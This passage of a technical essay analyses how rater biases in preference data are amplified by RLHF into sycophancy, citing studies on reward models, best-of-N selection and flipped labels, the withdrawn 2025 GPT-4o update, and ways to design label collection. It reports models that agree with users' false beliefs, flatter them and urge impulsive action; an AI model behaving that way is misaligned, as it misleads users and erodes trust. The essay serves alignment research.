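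Existing studies hold content nearly, but not completely, constant. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), 45% of participants preferred research abstracts that a language model had edited, while human-written and fully generated ones got 27–28% each. The preference came mainly from a group given extra information, so knowing how the abstracts were written may have contributed. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had improved. Raters tended to find the improved texts clearer and more exciting, but they disagreed over which were more trustworthy and authentic. Averaging their scores would therefore preserve the shared view that the improved texts were clearer, while the opposing views on trustworthiness would largely cancel out.

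Editing can also change the content, for instance by dropping a qualification. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts for rewriting an answer to make it vaguer, then rewriting the result to make it precise again at about the same length. If raters compared the two rewrites instead of a rewrite and the original, the main difference would be vagueness, because both would have the rewriting model's style.

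The best way to test why raters prefer confident answers is to have some of them check the facts first. Suppose raters compare two correct answers about the boiling point of water on Everest that differ only in tone, and a random half look up the boiling point before choosing. Raters who enjoy a confident tone will still choose the confident answer after checking, but those who took the tone as a sign of truth will no longer have a reason to. If 60% of unchecked raters and 54% of those who checked chose the confident answer, the preference for it would fall from 0.41 to 0.16 in log-odds. The drop of 0.25 would reflect reliance on tone as evidence, and the remaining 0.16 would be closer to taste.

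To test whether raters prefer agreement, a study could keep both answers the same and change only the user's guess. Raters would compare "about 70 °C" with "100 °C" when the user has guessed 70 °C and when the user has guessed 100 °C. The correct answer doesn't change, so any increase in support for "100 °C" when the user guessed it would come from the guess.

Researchers can also measure what people achieve with an answer. In Naveed and Fain's writing task, people drafted two emails, received feedback from one of four versions of the model and revised their drafts. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality between versions, although people rated the accuracy-first version lower. The study had only about 50 people per version and used a language model as the grader, so it could have missed a modest difference. Still, people rated the versions differently without a detectable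 difference in their finished emails, so the ratings at least partly reflected something other than help with the task.

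## How training enlarges the errors that remain

Most of the shared leanings described so far are modest. In Anthropic's 2022 data, for example, the more agreeable of two answers won about 59% of the time. A language model that copied this leaning would agree with users slightly too often. Reinforcement learning instead favors answers that score well, so a small, reliable advantage in the scores can become something the model does most of the time.

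### How a score advantage becomes a habit

The penalty for drifting from the starting point, the base model, is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different answers have moved. Training maximizes the average reward minus the KL divergence divided by β, the optimization pressure. (Many papers use β for the weight of the penalty, which is 1 divided by this β.)

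The model that maximizes this quantity has a known form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write as

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here π_base(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the base model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, *r* is the answer's reward, and *Z* rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. Training thus multiplies each answer's base probability by *e*^(β*r*). *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) solved the same formula for the reward, so its method, DPO, can train on pairs without a separate reward model.

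*Z* cancels when we compare two answers. The trained model's log-odds of giving A rather than B are the base model's log-odds plus β times the difference in reward, so training multiplies any bias in the rewards by β.

Suppose a user guesses that water boils at 100 °C on Everest, and the model can either agree or correct the user. If 60% of raters choose the agreeing answer, it scores higher than the correction by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The base model agrees 30% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 7. At β = 5, training multiplies those odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, so the model now agrees 76% of the time. The table gives the result for other rater percentages and values of β, with the same 30% base rate.

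| Raters who choose agreement | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 5% | 1% |
| 52.5% | 32% | 41% | 54% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

Even a 52.5% preference, about as strong as the one for bold text in the French votes, makes a noticeable difference. In the top row, where most raters prefer the correction, the same process suppresses agreement.

These figures assume that all agreeing answers share one score and all corrections another, that the reward model has learned the raters' log-odds exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. In practice, answers vary and training usually stops early. The value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

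Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a perfect reward model would not prevent this enlargement. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers and training has no penalty for departing from the base model, the trained model always gives that answer. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 1, the model reproduces the raters' proportions, but only if the base model gave both answers equally often. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would reproduce the proportions from any base model. It would keep a 60% majority at 60%, whether that majority reflected a legitimate preference or a shared mistake.

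### Random and shared errors after training

Random errors shrink the score gaps, while a shared bias can reverse them. Training makes this difference much more important. The table shows results for the original Everest pair, in which one answer is hesitant and correct and the other is confident and wrong, assuming that the base model gives each answer half the time and that β is 5.

| Raters | Raters who choose the correct answer | Trained model gives the correct answer |
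|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 75% | 99.6% |
| Well informed, but one click in five is random | 70% | 98.6% |
| Swayed by the confident tone | 40% | 12% |

The random clicks caused a loss of five percentage points among the raters but only one in the trained model. A developer could recover that point by raising β. But when the tone is misleading, raising β strengthens the preference for the wrong answer.

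*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves that a language model can absorb the raters' average bias but not each rater's deviation from it, because the model never sees who is rating. In a small team, however, idiosyncratic biases may not average out to zero. In the earlier example of raters who like or dislike the word "I", the average bias was typically 0.22 with five raters and 0.08 with 40. At β = 5, biases of these sizes toward the word would turn an even split into about 75% in its favor with five raters and 60% with 40.

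Majority voting can enlarge these errors further. If the developer had stored the majority vote of 11 raters for each pair, the 60% leaning towards agreement would have become 75% in the labels before training. Training at β = 5 would then raise the rate of agreement from 30% to 99%.

### When training makes a model more agreeable

Shapira and colleagues drop the assumption that all agreeing answers share one score. They study prompts that convey a false belief and ask when training makes the model endorse it more often. This happens exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the multiplier *e*^(β*r*) across the base model's own answers. If every answer either agrees or does not, the change in the rate of agreement is

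$$p_\beta - p = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

where *p* is the base rate, *m*₁ is the average multiplier among agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the average among the rest. In the worked case, *p* is 0.3. If the correction's reward is 0, then *m*₀ is 1, *m*₁ is 7.6 and *Z* is 2.98, which gives the same rise of 46 points.

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is tiny when the base model almost never agrees, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence in its own knowledge protects it. This protection weakens under strong pressure. With the same 60% leaning, a base rate of 1% rises to 7% at β = 5 and 37% at β = 10.

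Under weak pressure, the multiplier is close to 1 + β*r*, so only the average rewards matter, and agreement increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under strong pressure, the few highest-scoring answers dominate and can reverse this result. For example, suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while nine corrections in ten score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually well written, scores 2. Agreement has the higher average, and at β = 1 it rises from a base rate of 30% to 42%. But at β = 5 it falls to 3%, because the model now writes the excellent correction most of the time. Similarly, a rare but very appealing piece of flattery could come to dominate even if corrections score higher on average.

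To trace the average rewards back to the raters, Shapira and colleagues define a bias statistic on mixed pairs, which contain one agreeing answer and one correction. They take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer in each pair, then average over the pairs the base model would produce. If a Bradley–Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly and the data are unlimited, this statistic equals the difference in average reward between agreeing answers and corrections.

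The statistic can therefore be negative even when raters choose agreement in most mixed pairs. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is absurd and wins 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but the absurd answer's log-odds of −4.60 pull the average log-odds down to −0.09, so very light training would make the model agree less. This effect disappears once β exceeds about 0.1. At β = 5, agreement rises from 30% to about 75%, because the model can drop the absurd answers and keep the plausible ones.

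Real choices seldom fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the statistic is +0.32 but the fitted rewards favor correction. They also prove that the statistic reliably predicts the direction when it is large enough relative to the model's errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's estimates of them are off by two percentage points on average, a statistic above 0.22 is sufficient. A uniform 60% leaning gives a statistic of 0.41, well above that threshold.

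This bias favors the user's view, whichever side of a debate the user takes. Balancing a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from people who believe a claim and people who deny it would not cancel the bias, since raters could favor agreement in both groups. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that rater may believe the mistake in the prompt.

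### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models meet the condition. The models had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and all were trained on human comparisons. In some prompts, the user added a doubtful belief to a factual question, such as whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer by asking if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to correct any mistake.

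Answers that agreed with the user had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, but training against these reward models would still encourage the error on about a third.

The 30–40% figure may reflect more than a preference for agreement. The instruction to support the user probably also produced a warmer, less hedged style, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no misconception, such as one that asks the model for its favorite color and suggests blue.

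They then tested whether the reward gap predicts the effect of optimization. In best-of-*N* selection, a language model writes *N* answers and a program returns the one with the highest reward, so a larger *N* means stronger optimization for reward. As *N* grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The result is more convincing because the researchers had measured the gaps on answers from a different language model.

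Best-of-*N* selection depends only on the order of the scores. If a base model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, the best of four answers agrees unless all four are corrections. The selected answer therefore agrees 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), the same rate as in the worked case at β = 5.

Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after full reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. This fits the theory, but a single comparison can't show that the reward gap caused the increase.

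### Planted names and longer answers

Researchers can measure how much a bias grows from labels to behavior only if they know its original size, so Ferrara and colleagues planted one. They added a signature with a first name to every answer in an existing preference dataset and had 60 simulated raters vote on the pairs. On average, these raters favored names associated with women by about 1.0 in log-odds, enough for an answer with such a name to win 73% of votes between otherwise equal answers.

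Before DPO training, the 0.5-billion-parameter model signed with women's names 50% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model did so 47% of the time. After training, the rates were 96% and 97%.

Most of the simulated raters also favored names associated with Black people, but a third had the opposite preference. The favored names therefore won only 67% of votes between answers that differed only in the name, yet both trained models used them 99% of the time. For the smaller model, the formula would give 99% at a β of about 6.6.

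The results were less uniform with real raters. Ferrara and colleagues used MultiPref, whose raters favored clearly longer answers by 0.99 in log-odds and answers with Markdown formatting by 0.98. DPO training lengthened the smaller model's average answer from 289 to 385 tokens and the larger model's from 310 to 378. The share of answers with formatting rose from 58% to 62% in the smaller model and from 56% to 57% in the larger one, which is within the variation between training runs.

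The two log-odds are less comparable than their similar values suggest. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted the formatting rate for answer length, but the 0.98 in the labels is unadjusted. Formatted answers tend to be longer, so part of the apparent preference for formatting may be a preference for length. Longer answers can also be better, and the experiment does not separate useful extra tokens from useless ones. The size of a preference in the labels is therefore a poor guide to how much training will change a particular behavior.

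Errors can grow even before the language model trains. *WorldPM* (2025) found that reward models' choices followed style more closely than people's choices did, so the models had exaggerated a leaning already in the labels. They learned early to predict pairs in which the longer answer won, and improved only gradually on pairs in which the shorter one did. The exaggeration tended to shrink as models and datasets grew. More labels can therefore reduce the bias that the reward model adds, but they don't remove the raters' own bias.

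*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also links reward models' superficial preferences to patterns in their training data. The reward models and language-model judges it tested preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordier ones 60.1% of the time.

### What switched answers do and do not measure

Random errors seem fairly harmless in these calculations, but many of them could still spoil a dataset. Wu uses two experiments to argue that human preferences may be unstable enough for this to matter.

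The first is the study of switched answers described in the section on anchoring. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 switches, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. Language models then classified the participants' justifications without access to who had noticed a switch, and Wu checked the results by hand.

| What the justification drew on | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
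| The participant objected to the switch | 18 | 9.0% |
| The answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| The answer shown in its place | 42 | 21.0% |
| Neither answer in particular | 71 | 35.5% |

Participants clearly adopted the switched answer in only about a fifth of trials. In more than a third, they gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they had apparently not changed their minds. Some may have noticed the switch and said nothing, since nine people who never objected during the task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

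The 91% figure measures how well people catch a switch that someone else has made, not how often real preference labels are wrong. Wu's software changed the answer after the participant had chosen, whereas an ordinary platform stores the original choice. A rater can choose carefully and correctly and still fail to notice a later switch.

Wu also notes that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and suggests that many of the labels may be unstable. This evidence is more relevant, but two people can disagree about a close pair without either being mistaken.

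### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In the second experiment, Wu randomly flipped between 10% and 50% of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data, and tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

Like random clicks, random flips should shrink the score gaps without reversing them. Wu measured the average margin by which the preferred answer outscored the rejected one. Halving this margin required flipping 16.3% of the labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. These flips were in addition to errors already in the data.

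Accuracy, the usual test, hardly showed the damage. In the smaller model, it fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, not on the size of the gap.

Flipping labels increased the correlation between reward and length from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% flipped, so training harder on these scores would favor length more than before. A developer could raise β to compensate if flips only shrank every gap by the same proportion, but raising β would not undo this change in what the scores reflected. With half the labels flipped at random, the labels contained no information and so could not favor longer answers, yet the ranking of answers by score still correlated with their ranking by length at 0.39. This correlation must have come from the reward model or its training.

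Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively, either on the pairs with the largest score margins or on those with the smallest. The table shows how often the smaller reward model's preferred answer then differed from that of the model trained on the original labels.

| Labels flipped | Test pairs with a different preferred answer |
|---|---|
| 30% at random | 20% |
| The clearest 30% | 23% |
| The closest 30% | 40% |
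| 50% at random | 44% |

Wu concludes that errors on ambiguous pairs do far more damage than the same number of errors on clear ones, and that people are most likely to be unreliable on the ambiguous pairs. But flipping all the close pairs is a systematic error. If the better answer wins 55% of close comparisons, it still wins 52% after 30% of them are flipped at random, but only 45% after all of them are flipped. The reward model then learns the opposite preference from consistently reversed labels. A rater who finds two answers hard to separate is more likely to choose almost at random, which would pull the better answer's share towards 50% but not below it.

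The experiment therefore shows what would happen if something pushed most raters the wrong way on close pairs, as a confident tone might. It doesn't show that ordinary uncertainty does the same harm. Flipping all the clearest pairs is also systematic, but it did little damage, and the reason is less obvious. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute more to what a reward model learns.

Finally, Wu used best-of-*N* selection to test how flipped labels affect the answers users would receive. A language model generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. Reward models trained on flipped labels selected among them, and the reward model trained on the original labels scored the selections. When the original-label model also made the selections, its scores improved by 0.335. When the selecting model had been trained with half the labels flipped, the improvement was practically zero, although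 that model's own scores kept rising as *N* grew. Because the scoring model was trained on the original labels, it would have given higher scores to answers that fit any bias the original raters shared. The test can therefore detect harm from added random errors but not from a shared preference for confident answers.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

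OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account published on May 2, explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the update had added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that the update's changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable answers, and that this had probably amplified the shift.

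A calculation with invented numbers shows how a change in weights could have this effect. OpenAI's account gives neither the actual weights nor how strongly its users' ratings lean toward agreement. Suppose the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.3 lower than a correction, and user feedback scores it 0.5 higher. If user feedback has 20% of the weight, the combined signal penalizes agreement by 0.14, and at β = 5 the rate of agreeing answers falls from a base of 30% to about 18%. If user feedback has 60% of the weight, the combined signal favors agreement by 0.18, and the rate rises from 30% to about 51%, even though users' preferences are the same in both cases.

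OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and the company did not say how much of the problem came from user feedback. The case is therefore consistent with the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe but can't confirm it.

OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it went ahead partly because the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. In such trials, OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and usage. If users tend to reward agreement, their ratings would favor a sycophantic model both in training and in the trial meant to catch its faults.

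## Designing collection so that errors cancel

Developers have a better chance of stopping an error, such as raters favoring answers that agree with them, before raters record their labels than afterward. They can design collection to make a shared bias push different labels in opposite directions, to remove its cause, or to measure its size.

| Error | Remedy | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
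|---|---|---|---|
| Position effect | Show both orders equally often | Almost none | Strong, since the offset follows from symmetry |
| Influence of preceding items | A separate random order for each rater | Almost none | Strong for carry-over, but fatigue remains |
| Framing effect | Several wordings, assigned at random | Writing and testing them | Good for detecting a difference, none for a correct midpoint |
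| Idiosyncratic bias | A cap on each rater's share | Slower collection | Sound arithmetic, mixed results in practice |
| Bias shared within one group | Raters whose leanings differ | Wider recruitment | Plausible but little tested |
| Anchoring on suggestions | A recorded judgment before the suggestion | A second decision | Experiments on AI advice, not on preference pairs |
| Missed factual errors | Sources, time and a separate accuracy question | More time per pair | Controlled tests of sources, with gains that faded |
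| Choices without a preference | A "no preference" answer | Fewer usable choices | Mixed |
| Liking for agreement | A rater who did not write the prompt | Less knowledge of what the author wanted | Untested conjecture |
| Shared bias on checkable facts | Planted pairs with known answers | A few percent of the judgments | Sound arithmetic, for facts only |

### Position, sequence and wording

Showing both orders equally often keeps a position effect from reversing a preference. Choosing the order at random for each comparison works nearly as well as splitting the orders exactly evenly. With the earlier push of 0.8 towards the left side and a true difference of 0.5, the share of raters choosing the better answer in 100 comparisons typically varies by 4.9 percentage points with random order and 4.5 with an even split.

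Some developers also remove raters who favor one side. *Towards Unified Evaluation of Prompt Enhancers for Video Generation* (2026) describes a project that randomized sides, tested each rater for a significant left or right preference, and discarded every judgment from those who had one. This catches people who barely look at the content, but it misses mild leanings. The test needs about 200 comparisons per rater to have an 80% chance of detecting someone who picks the left side 60% of the time, and about 2,700 for a leaning as small as the 52.7% in *SocialArena*. At the usual 5% threshold, it also removes about one in 20 of the raters who have no leaning.

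When each rater sees the items in a separate random order, the influence of preceding items can average out. Zouhar and colleagues also let translators change earlier scores, which previous interfaces had not allowed. A rater who realizes halfway through that she started out too strict can then correct those scores.

Unlike the two screen orders, different wordings of a question do not produce equal and opposite errors. Suppose 75% of informed raters would choose the correct Everest answer, a gap of 1.10 in log-odds. When the question is "Which answer is better?", the wrong answer's confident tone reduces that gap by 1.50, and 40% of raters choose the correct answer. When the question is "Which answer would you rely on?", raters are more careful, so the tone reduces the gap by only 0.70, and 60% choose correctly. If each rater gets one of the two questions at random, the correct answer wins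 50% of the votes and the reward model scores both answers equally.

The midpoint is wrong here because both wordings produce errors in the same direction. Adding a third question, "Which answer is more accurate?", might lead 71% of its raters to choose the correct answer, but the overall share would rise only to 57%, which is still too low. But the same 40% and 60% could come from a pair on which informed raters would split evenly. The midpoint would then be right, so the votes aren't enough to tell whether it is.

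Randomizing the wording is still useful. The developer can tell from the 20-point difference that at least one question is not measuring what it should. Randomizing also prevents a wording from being used mostly with one kind of answer, as would happen if the developer rewrote the question just as a new model's answers arrived.

### Dividing the work among raters

Capping each rater's share of the labels limits idiosyncratic bias. When Marek supplied 30% of the labels in a team of 40, the team was equivalent to about 10 equally active raters. Capping his share at 5% raises that number to 39 and halves the typical leftover bias about the word "I", from 0.16 to 0.08. The main drawback is that collection takes longer, because the fastest raters reach their limit and stop.

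In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) tested whether dividing work equally among raters makes rankings of translation systems more repeatable. They simulated many studies by sampling from nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, then measured how often a repeated study would agree with every significant difference the first one found between systems. Equal workloads made the English–German rankings more repeatable, but very unequal workloads worked better for English–Chinese.

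Riley and colleagues trace the conflict to the raters. The English–Chinese raters often disagreed about a single document but ranked the systems similarly over all the documents they shared. When one rater handled most of a batch, the ranking was much the same whichever rater it was, while splitting the batch added noise. The researchers still recommend equal workloads, along with clear guidelines and training to reduce that noise. They also acknowledge that repeatable rankings may be wrong. If every rater preferred fluent but unfaithful translations, repeating the evaluation would reproduce the same error.

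The clearest result favored having one rater judge every system's version of a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled repeatability compared with no grouping, because a harsh rater is then harsh on every system. Pairwise comparisons have the same protection, since one rater judges both responses.

Raters should also move between batches. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that having a different team rate each batch adds variation. In simulations based on a toxicity dataset, accounting for this variation raised the ideal number of raters per item from 9 to 20.

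A cap can conflict with efforts to get the most information from each judgment. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that choose both the next comparison and its rater, using an estimate of how closely each rater's choices follow the reward scores. If the scores already favor a confident tone, Joan's choices will follow them closely, and a program that selects such raters may send her more work, though a cap would limit the damage.

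Recruiting people with different leanings can offset a bias that one group shares. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes the recruitment for PRISM, which surveyed 1,500 people in 75 countries and included census-representative samples from Britain and the United States. All the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers, so they may still have shared some leanings.

Suppose one group leans towards confident answers by 0.6 in log-odds and another leans away from them by 0.2. An equal mixture leans towards them by about 0.2. If the second group also leans towards them, by 0.2, an equal mixture leans towards them by about 0.4, and no mixture of the two groups can reach zero. Nationality or age may not predict these leanings well, so a developer has to measure the leanings to know whether diversity will help.

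In *Blind Spots and Biases*, Gautam and Srinath (2024) recommend diverse raters, rotating assignments, and training followed by discussions that align raters' interpretations. They report no tests of these measures, and some may work against each other. Discussion can clear up an ambiguous guideline, but it can also lead a diverse team to adopt one member's mistake.

### Judging before advice, and with sources

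When raters see the same suggestion, their votes are no longer independent, as Schroeder and colleagues' experiment with suggested labels showed. To guard against this, developers can record each rater's choice before showing the suggestion, then record any change. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which deciding first made people less likely to rely too much on AI advice. Keeping both choices also lets developers see how often raters abandon a correct answer for a wrong suggestion.

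Another option is to hide the AI's verdict from the human raters and combine it with their votes afterwards. Jain and colleagues did this with 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Their AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and a majority vote of unassisted people judged 80.6% correctly. Using the human vote only where the fact-checker's confidence was 62% or lower raised accuracy to 89.3%. They chose that cutoff because it worked well on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

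On the 280 low-confidence sentences, showing raters only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. In a later round with the same aid, individual accuracy was 75.1% and majority-vote accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 71.3% for the earlier unassisted vote. Some of those raters had practiced in between, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the sources. But the vote's lead of more than nine points over individuals suggests that many of the remaining errors differed from rater to rater. Sources may therefore both correct individual mistakes and reduce raters' shared reliance on tone, leaving errors that a vote can cancel.

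Practice may help as much as any aid. Unassisted individual accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, though part of the rise may have come from weaker raters dropping out. By the last round, showing raters sources no longer helped, and showing them the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Developers should therefore retest aids as raters gain experience.

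### Separate questions and separate claims

A single overall choice doesn't show whether a rater valued an answer's accuracy or its tone. Asking about each separately can reveal a conflict. If 60% of raters prefer the confident Everest answer but only 45% call it more accurate, the majority verdicts differ, and the developer can store both results.

*Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) used a similar design to compare AI answers with real ones from an online platform. All 100 raters judged 400 pairs, choosing which answer seemed more human and which they preferred. The researchers measured how often the majority chose a different answer for each question. The same calculation would work for accuracy and overall preference.

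Raters who get a separate accuracy question also need sources, because the question doesn't give them knowledge they lack. Joan would still judge accuracy by tone, and Hosking and colleagues' raters judged an answer's facts less favorably when the answer was irrelevant. Having different people answer the two questions would also keep the first answer from influencing the second.

A rating interface can also direct raters' attention to content by breaking up the text. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested one that uses GPT-4 to split each of two answers into short claims. It shows less relevant claims in lighter gray and draws lines between similar claims in the two answers. Raters can still read the original text.

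The 160 participants each judged five pairs with this interface and five with an ordinary one, in counterbalanced order. Their choices matched the labels in Anthropic's 2022 preference data 66.3% of the time with the new interface and 61.6% with the ordinary one. The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants who were not fully certain of every choice. Each pair took an average of 18 seconds longer with the new interface. If raters disagreed with the labels independently of one another, a majority of three people using the ordinary interface would match the labels 67.1% of the time, but this would require three times as many judgments.

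Shi and colleagues call this match "accuracy", but the stored labels were also chosen by crowdworkers. If the original raters and the new ones both liked a confident tone, their shared bias would count as accuracy, and an interface that removed the bias could score worse. The experiment suggests that splitting answers reduces random error, but it can't show whether shared bias fell. The researchers also excluded short answers, pairs with large differences in length and questions that required specialist knowledge.

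The interface may introduce a bias of its own, because the same software marks which claims matter for every rater. Removing the gray shading lowered the match from 66.7% to about 63% in a follow-up with 36 people, and removing the links lowered it to 65.7%. With only about 108 judgments per version, these differences could easily be due to chance. Shi and colleagues say the design is unsuitable for judging tone, coherence or style as a whole.

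### Training raters to follow a rule

A developer can teach raters how to choose instead of changing the screen. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle moves around a grid, loses points for each move and collects coins on its way to a goal. Participants learned the scoring and then compared pairs of short paths.

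The study's two rules for evaluating a path were to add up its points and to judge how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available. The rules can favor different paths, since a driver may pick up several coins while heading away from the goal. Some groups practiced applying a rule, others only saw a reworded question, and control groups got neither.

| Intervention | Rule | Choices followed the rule more closely | Learned reward improved |
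|---|---|---|---|
| Training, same game | Add up points | Yes | No, it got worse |
| Training, same game | Judge decisions | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Add up points | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Judge decisions | No clear change | Yes |
| Reworded question | Add up points | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Reworded question | Judge decisions | No significant change | Yes |

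Training had a clear effect in the game people practiced, but only the simpler rule carried over to a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the harder rule tired people out. They also note that untrained people already tended to judge decisions, which left less room for improvement. With 9 or 10 people in each group, the study could easily have missed modest effects.

The question could also push people in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the researchers asked which path people would "prefer to start with", hoping to draw attention to where each path led, but choices moved significantly towards the rule about good decisions.

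None of these experiments used text. Raters of chatbot answers would need training in something like "check the claims before considering the tone", which is harder to define and to practice with feedback. Training also works by making raters more alike. It can remove a shared bias if the rule is right, but a bad rule introduces a new one, as may have happened when InstructGPT's raters learned to reward hedging.

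Raters' beliefs about the model can have a similar effect. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater may choose the cliff road if they think the car drives perfectly, and the longer road if they doubt its skill. The paper's human study found that simple priming changed people's beliefs about an agent's abilities, which in turn changed their preferences. If the instructions exaggerate what a model can do, every rater receives the same misleading cue.

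### Raters without a preference, and raters who wrote the prompt

A forced choice can turn indifference into bias. Suppose 30% of raters see no difference between a confident and a hesitant answer, and the rest split evenly. If 65% of the indifferent raters choose the confident answer, it gets 54.5% of the votes and the reward model scores it 0.18 higher. If the indifferent raters could click "no preference" instead, the remaining votes would split evenly.

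The button helps only if raters use it, and in the 2022 hate speech experiment fewer than 3% of answers were "don't know". Some guidelines discourage raters from using it. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) has raters highlight passages they like and dislike before choosing, but tells them to declare a tie "very, very rarely". This instruction stops raters from skipping hard comparisons, but it also pushes those who have no preference to choose.

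Developers should store "no preference" ratings rather than discard them. If 80 of 100 raters have no preference and the others split 12 to 8, discarding the 80 gives the leading response 60% of the vote. Counting each of the 80 as half a vote for each response gives it 52%.

A developer might also have someone other than the prompt's author rate the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write prompts are especially drawn to answers that agree with them, but this remains untested. A test could send half of the pairs to the person who wrote the prompt and half to someone else, chosen at random. It would need about 1,500 judgments in each group to detect a drop from 59% to 54% in how often raters prefer the answer that agrees more with the prompt's author.

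An outside rater can judge an answer to a question about boiling points as well as the person who asked it. But if someone asks for help with a letter to her sister, only she knows what she wants to say. Using outside raters for such requests may remove the user's bias toward responses that agree with her, but introduce errors because the raters have to guess what she wanted.

### Repeated and planted pairs

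Some errors will get past these measures, so a developer should reserve part of the budget for finding them. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small subset of items when testing everything would cost too much, although they don't know how small it can be. They found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral traits explained little of the variation in their measure of inconsistency. If that finding holds, a developer can't screen out inconsistent raters in advance and has to observe their choices.

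Suppose a developer repeats 600 pairs after several days, half in the original order and half reversed. If raters change their choice on 32% of the pairs in the original order, only a higher rate on the reversed pairs suggests a position effect. The difference between the two rates has a standard error of about four percentage points, so only a difference of roughly eight points or more would be distinguishable from chance. The same design can test the effect of rewording a question, with the original wording as the control.

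Measuring the average position effect doesn't require repeats, because with 10,000 randomly ordered pairs, the share of choices for the left side has a standard error of half a percentage point. Repeats are needed only to find position effects that cancel out across raters.

They can't reveal a leaning that a rater applies consistently, such as Joan's trust in a confident tone or an unusual reading of "helpful". Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters, or testing whether different groups respond differently to the same items, to find differences in how raters interpret the criteria.

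To detect Joan's error, the developer needs to plant pairs with known correct answers and varied styles. In 200 pairs, the correct answer is hesitant and the wrong one confident, and in another 200 the styles are reversed. Suppose raters choose the correct answer in 40% of the first set and 93% of the second, or −0.40 and 2.60 in log-odds. The average, 1.10, measures how strongly raters favor the correct answer when style gives neither side an advantage. Half the difference, 1.50, measures how strongly a confident tone sways them, with a standard error of about 0.16.

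Both sets are necessary because with only the first, the developer would know that raters often choose wrongly, but not whether tone or ignorance was the cause. The planted pairs must also resemble the rest of the dataset, since tone may influence raters less on easy questions.

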